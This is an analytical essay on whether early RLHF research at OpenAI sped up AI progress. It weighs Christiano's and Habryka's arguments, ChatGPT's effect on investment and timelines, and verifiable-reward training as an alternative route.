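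Other companies adopted RLHF quickly after ChatGPT. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a survey published in July 2023, lists Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 among the models tuned with RLHF, along with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Meta released Llama 2 less than eight months after ChatGPT. Google and Meta clearly had the skill and the money to use the method, but by then they could read OpenAI's papers, which described the loss functions, the labelers' instructions and the dataset sizes, and see how popular ChatGPT was. The time they needed to copy the method is therefore only a lower limit on the time they would have needed to develop it themselves.

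### Christiano's argument, step by step

Christiano's case that the early work changed little rests on three premises:

1. At first, RLHF was only slightly better than imitation and other substitutes.
2. As its advantage grew, other developers had more reason to build it.
3. They would have responded quickly enough that little was lost in the meantime.

If all three are true, the absence of early RLHF research would have done little harm at any time. The method would not have been very useful at first, and somebody would probably have developed it by the time it was.

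The expected loss in any year is the value of the method's advantage that year multiplied by the probability that nobody else has developed it yet. The table gives an example with invented numbers. In the third column, others respond promptly, and in the fourth, they respond a year later.

| Year | Value of RLHF's advantage | Chance that it is still missing | Chance if others respond a year later |
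|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | $5 million | 85% | 95% |
| 3 | $50 million | 40% | 85% |
| 4 | $500 million | 5% | 40% |

The expected loss over four years is about $50 million, or 9% of the method's total value, if other developers respond promptly, and about $248 million, or 45%, if they respond a year later. The delay makes the loss five times as large because the advantage grows so fast. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how quickly other developers would have noticed the advantage and acted on it.

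### Was the early advantage small?

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. OpenAI sold models tuned with FeedME for most of 2022, although it already had a PPO model that labelers preferred to a supervised one. Switching from FeedME to PPO made little difference on language-understanding tests. The university projects also fit this pattern, since a gain of one BLEU point is a respectable research result but few companies would reorganize their work to get it.

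Some people outside OpenAI did see a large advantage. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note written soon after OpenAI published the work, predicted that it would be "a big deal". The note argued that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested, because a small InstructGPT model could match the largest GPT-3. That result, however, reflects imitation as well as RLHF. The note also recommended finding out how much of the effect came from the algorithm and how much from the preference data.

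The first premise is weaker for rare bad answers, which Habryka thought developers could control better with RLHF. Christiano replied that supervised data seemed to specify the desired behaviour in finer detail, but that supervised fine-tuning worked less well. Both thought RLHF had some advantage, and a company worried about its reputation might have valued that advantage highly even if average quality hardly changed.

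### Would other developers have noticed?

Habryka recalls Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT's release, that the lack of RLHF was probably not holding back commercial use of language models, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would have been working on the method. Habryka acknowledged that he might be misremembering. The argument works only if those people could have recognised that RLHF would be commercially valuable.

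Christiano's explanation of ChatGPT's success weakens his premise that other developers would have responded quickly. He attributed the success to a large gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do. In 2022 many developers apparently underestimated the models too. OpenAI had been selling access to capable models for some time, and its competitors had capable models of their own, yet no competitor had released a free general chatbot that became nearly as popular. If the industry could overlook that opportunity, it could also have overlooked the value of RLHF.

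He expected the gap to close soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. But it was also an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, so its release date is better evidence of how long the gap would have lasted without ChatGPT than of how long it would have lasted without RLHF research.

Habryka also relied on how long nobody else had acted. He put the interval between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which helps his case. However, a developer needed a strong pretrained model to produce a good assistant with RLHF, and for part of that period few companies had one. Competitors therefore could have built an RLHF chatbot, and did not, for less time than the full interval.

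Christiano described a more general disagreement behind these details, saying that he tends to give more weight to fundamentals, such as better models and more computing, while Habryka tends to see events as more dependent on chance and individual choices. Christiano also found Habryka's explanations implausible for other technologies. The early university work on text supports Christiano's view of the idea itself, since several groups reached similar designs within about two years. Habryka's view is stronger for the industrial version, because a few people who moved between three companies did most of the work before ChatGPT.

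### John Schulman's team

Christiano's most specific evidence that someone else would have developed a similar method was the case of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had led the development of PPO. Christiano said Schulman turned to language models because GPT-3 had succeeded where other approaches had not, and would have done so without any earlier RLHF work. He expected that Schulman would then have built RLHF or something equally good.

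Habryka was unimpressed. He argued that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had forcefully told him it would speed up commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Schulman's later career partly supports Habryka's account of his motives. In August 2024 he left OpenAI for Anthropic and said he wanted to focus more on alignment. But a person can care about safety and still want to build a useful chatbot, and Schulman did build one. The larger problem with the example is that he worked at the same company as the original RLHF team and had access to its software, labelers and experience. His interests make it likely that OpenAI would have tried reinforcement learning on language models eventually, but they are weak evidence of how long the work would have taken him without that team's results.

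Christiano also thought that if developers had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, not that nobody had tried it. If cruder methods had been as good, the world would have lost little without RLHF. If they had been clearly worse, someone would have looked for a better method. This argument is persuasive about the long run, but it doesn't establish how many months or years developers would have spent on the worse methods first.

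### The claim that the work would not otherwise happen

Habryka accused supporters of RLHF research of making inconsistent arguments for it. For about two years before ChatGPT, he had argued with people who thought their work on RLHF was valuable partly because it might not happen without them. After ChatGPT, he said, supporters defended the same work by saying that somebody would have done it anyway.

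Christiano answered that he had always thought RLHF would happen. He believed that others would have developed it once it mattered commercially, but his team worked on it before then so that researchers could move on to harder problems sooner. He also wanted to steer developers towards a clean, flexible method and away from crude fixes that gave them no way to change the reward.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters a great deal, and that most contributions to science and engineering have only this kind of effect. He added that if the work did speed up capabilities, the harm would still have to be weighed against the benefits.

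Christiano's position is consistent if early RLHF was more useful to researchers than to companies. Suppose his team developed the method two years earlier than others would have, but companies had no profitable use for it until those two years had passed. Safety researchers would then have gained two years to study it, and commercial progress would hardly have changed.

But researchers gained less from the extra time than Christiano had hoped. He wanted to build on RLHF with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a difficult question. He had expected interesting results from these methods with a model the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but later said he had been off by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and began to work only on later models. Christiano considered this the most compelling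 argument against the value of his early work, since he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models. The argument also implies that a delay of a year or two might have set safety research back less than he had once thought.

### How much investment did ChatGPT bring?

The argument over timing led to attempts to estimate ChatGPT's effect. Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this was unreasonably high, partly because he thought Habryka meant investment in OpenAI. Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, including spending inside large companies.

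Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought that market conditions and the success of products could change the total by around half from one year to another, and that products accounted for about half of this variation. That left

$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion

at the low end and $125 billion at the high end. His $10 billion would be between 8% and 20% of that amount, which he considered reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

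Ten billion dollars is 5% of total investment if the total is $200 billion, and 2% if it is $500 billion. Much of the original disagreement had been about which total to use. Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had increased it by 2–5%.

Habryka's estimate of total investment was a guess, and one commenter thought it far too high. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, with two dollars of capital spending for every dollar of salary and average salaries of $300,000, each could hire about 55,000 people for AI work. The commenter put the companies' total headcounts at 100,000 to 200,000 and suggested about $50 billion for all four together. With the $100 billion that Habryka assumed for start-ups, total investment would then be $150 billion, and $10 billion would be nearly 7% of it. Habryka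 later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half because of the UBS report on its growth. An impact of $15 billion would be 3–7.5% of his original range for total investment.

Christiano had also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would make the effects of all the important causes add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. He later withdrew part of this objection. When independent causes add together, their variances add up, but their standard deviations don't. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each contribute a standard deviation of $10 billion, because

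√(100 × 10²) = 100

A product could therefore change investment by $10 billion and still account for only 1% of the variance.

A larger correction accounts for investment that would have come anyway. Christiano preferred to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. If GPT-4's release would have attracted the same $10 billion about three and a half months later, ChatGPT only brought that investment forward by that long.

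### From dollars to weeks

Christiano and Habryka then estimated how much sooner very powerful AI would arrive as a result. The figures below are informal guesses in response to different questions.

| What is removed from history | Who made the estimate | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| A 2–5% increase in investment lasting one year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| A 2–5% increase in total investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
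| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |

If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2–5% more money would produce 7 to 18 extra days of progress. Christiano's estimate of less than a week is lower because he expected diminishing returns and thought that money can't quickly buy some of what drives progress, such as skilled people.

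Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT was higher mainly because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most AI investment does. He guessed this made each dollar three to five times as effective, which turns Christiano's one to two weeks into three to ten. He raised his estimate further to allow for the small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and for the chance that the new investment would attract more. He said his total was not enormously far from Christiano's. He was also worried about the number of companies entering the field, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture well.

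Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI systems for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, but faster and more abrupt once people realized their mistake, because they would have had more room to increase spending. He expected this later speed-up to cancel most of the initial delay. If it cancelled three-quarters of a four-week delay, for instance, powerful AI would arrive only one week later.

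### The effect of RLHF research

Removing ChatGPT from history is very different from removing early RLHF research. Without the research, OpenAI might still have released a chatbot with supervised tuning, or somebody else might have developed RLHF in time. The effect of the research on timelines through ChatGPT is roughly

effect of ChatGPT × share due to RLHF × share not replaced

where the last factor is the part of RLHF's contribution that no substitute or later inventor would have supplied.

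Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Half of his 8 to 16 weeks is 4 to 8 weeks. If there was an even chance that somebody else would have supplied RLHF by then, that falls to 2 to 4 weeks. Christiano gave no number for RLHF's share, but he clearly thought it was small. If it was one-fifth, his 1 to 4 weeks become roughly 1.5 to 6 days, and the same even chance of replacement halves that. The even chance and the one-fifth are invented, but they show how two people who differ by a factor of about five on ChatGPT could differ by a factor of more than ten on the research.

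Christiano's published estimate of "a few days" covers his own involvement in both RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI, but not everyone else's work on the method. He did not derive it from the calculation above. He guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI during that period, though not among the top ten, and that he had increased the rate of progress by a few tenths of a percent. That percentage is consistent with "a few days", since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called both figures wild guesses.

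He also wrote that bringing forward a sudden public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused by a week would not be a major harm. That week is a change in when people notice what AI can do, whereas the few days are a change in when powerful AI arrives. Research could move the first date considerably while hardly moving the second.

### Verifiable rewards as another route

RLVR, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, might have brought reinforcement learning to language models even if nobody had used human comparisons. Researchers had been training text models with automatic rewards, and without a model of human preferences, since at least 2015, when a group at Facebook used scores such as BLEU. In 2022 a team at Salesforce did the same for code, rewarding a model when its programs passed software tests.

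The modern version nevertheless borrowed a good deal from RLHF. For Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI kept the usual RLHF objective and put a checking program in place of the reward model. DeepSeek trained R1 with a simplified form of PPO that has no value function. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

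If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training uses these advantages as RLHF does, with the same kind of penalty for drift.

RLVR may not have needed RLHF, even though they share these parts. PPO came from research on robots and games, and Jaques and colleagues had used a KL penalty with dialogue models by 2019. RLHF added several years of experience running such algorithms on very large language models, and the software to do it. Another company could have gained both by working on mathematics or code, but it would have had to solve the same engineering problems itself.

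DeepSeek also showed that preference training is not technically necessary before RLVR. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without demonstrations or human comparisons. R1-Zero learned to solve difficult mathematics problems, though its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. But by then the web contained many chatbot answers, so R1-Zero's pretraining data may have included traces of other companies' preference training.

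RLVR would probably have arrived later than RLHF did. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained at scale to reason by reinforcement learning, in September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT. Without RLHF, o1 might have come even later, because ChatGPT attracted money and researchers to the field, and RLHF may have been responsible for part of ChatGPT's success.

A developer who already had RLVR would have been close to inventing RLHF. A program can check a sum or run a software test, but it can't tell whether a condolence letter is tactful. To train on such requests in the same way, the developer would need another source of rewards, and a model trained on people's choices is an obvious one. Other researchers in summarization were already using word overlap as the reward, but summaries with high overlap often read badly, so Böhm and colleagues replaced it with a model of human ratings.

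The developer might also have used a language model as the judge and collected few or no human comparisons. Christiano says that he and others discussed at the time the possibility that later models would predict human judgements well enough that nobody would need to gather new ones. Olmo 3's preference stage used no human comparisons, so a developer can now work this way. If preference training had arrived several years later, RLHF in the narrow sense might have been brief or never existed, even though models would have ended up with similar training.

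RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes preference training and RLVR as complementary. Preference training changes whole responses and makes a model more flexible and engaging, while RLVR improves its performance on questions with checkable answers. If this is right, RLVR could have given developers a reason to build reinforcement learning systems for language models without RLHF, but it could not have replaced RLHF as a way to improve an assistant's manner.

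Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, the textbook that accompanies these lectures, gives RLHF more credit than Christiano did. It calls RLHF the technique that enabled ChatGPT's success and says that interest in RLHF led to modern post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, though RLHF is now only one part of it. The claim about ChatGPT has the same problem as Habryka's, because OpenAI never released a comparable chatbot without RLHF. The claim about post-training is easier to accept, but it only describes how developers actually got there. They could have achieved much the same result through supervised tuning and then RLVR, probably a year or more later.
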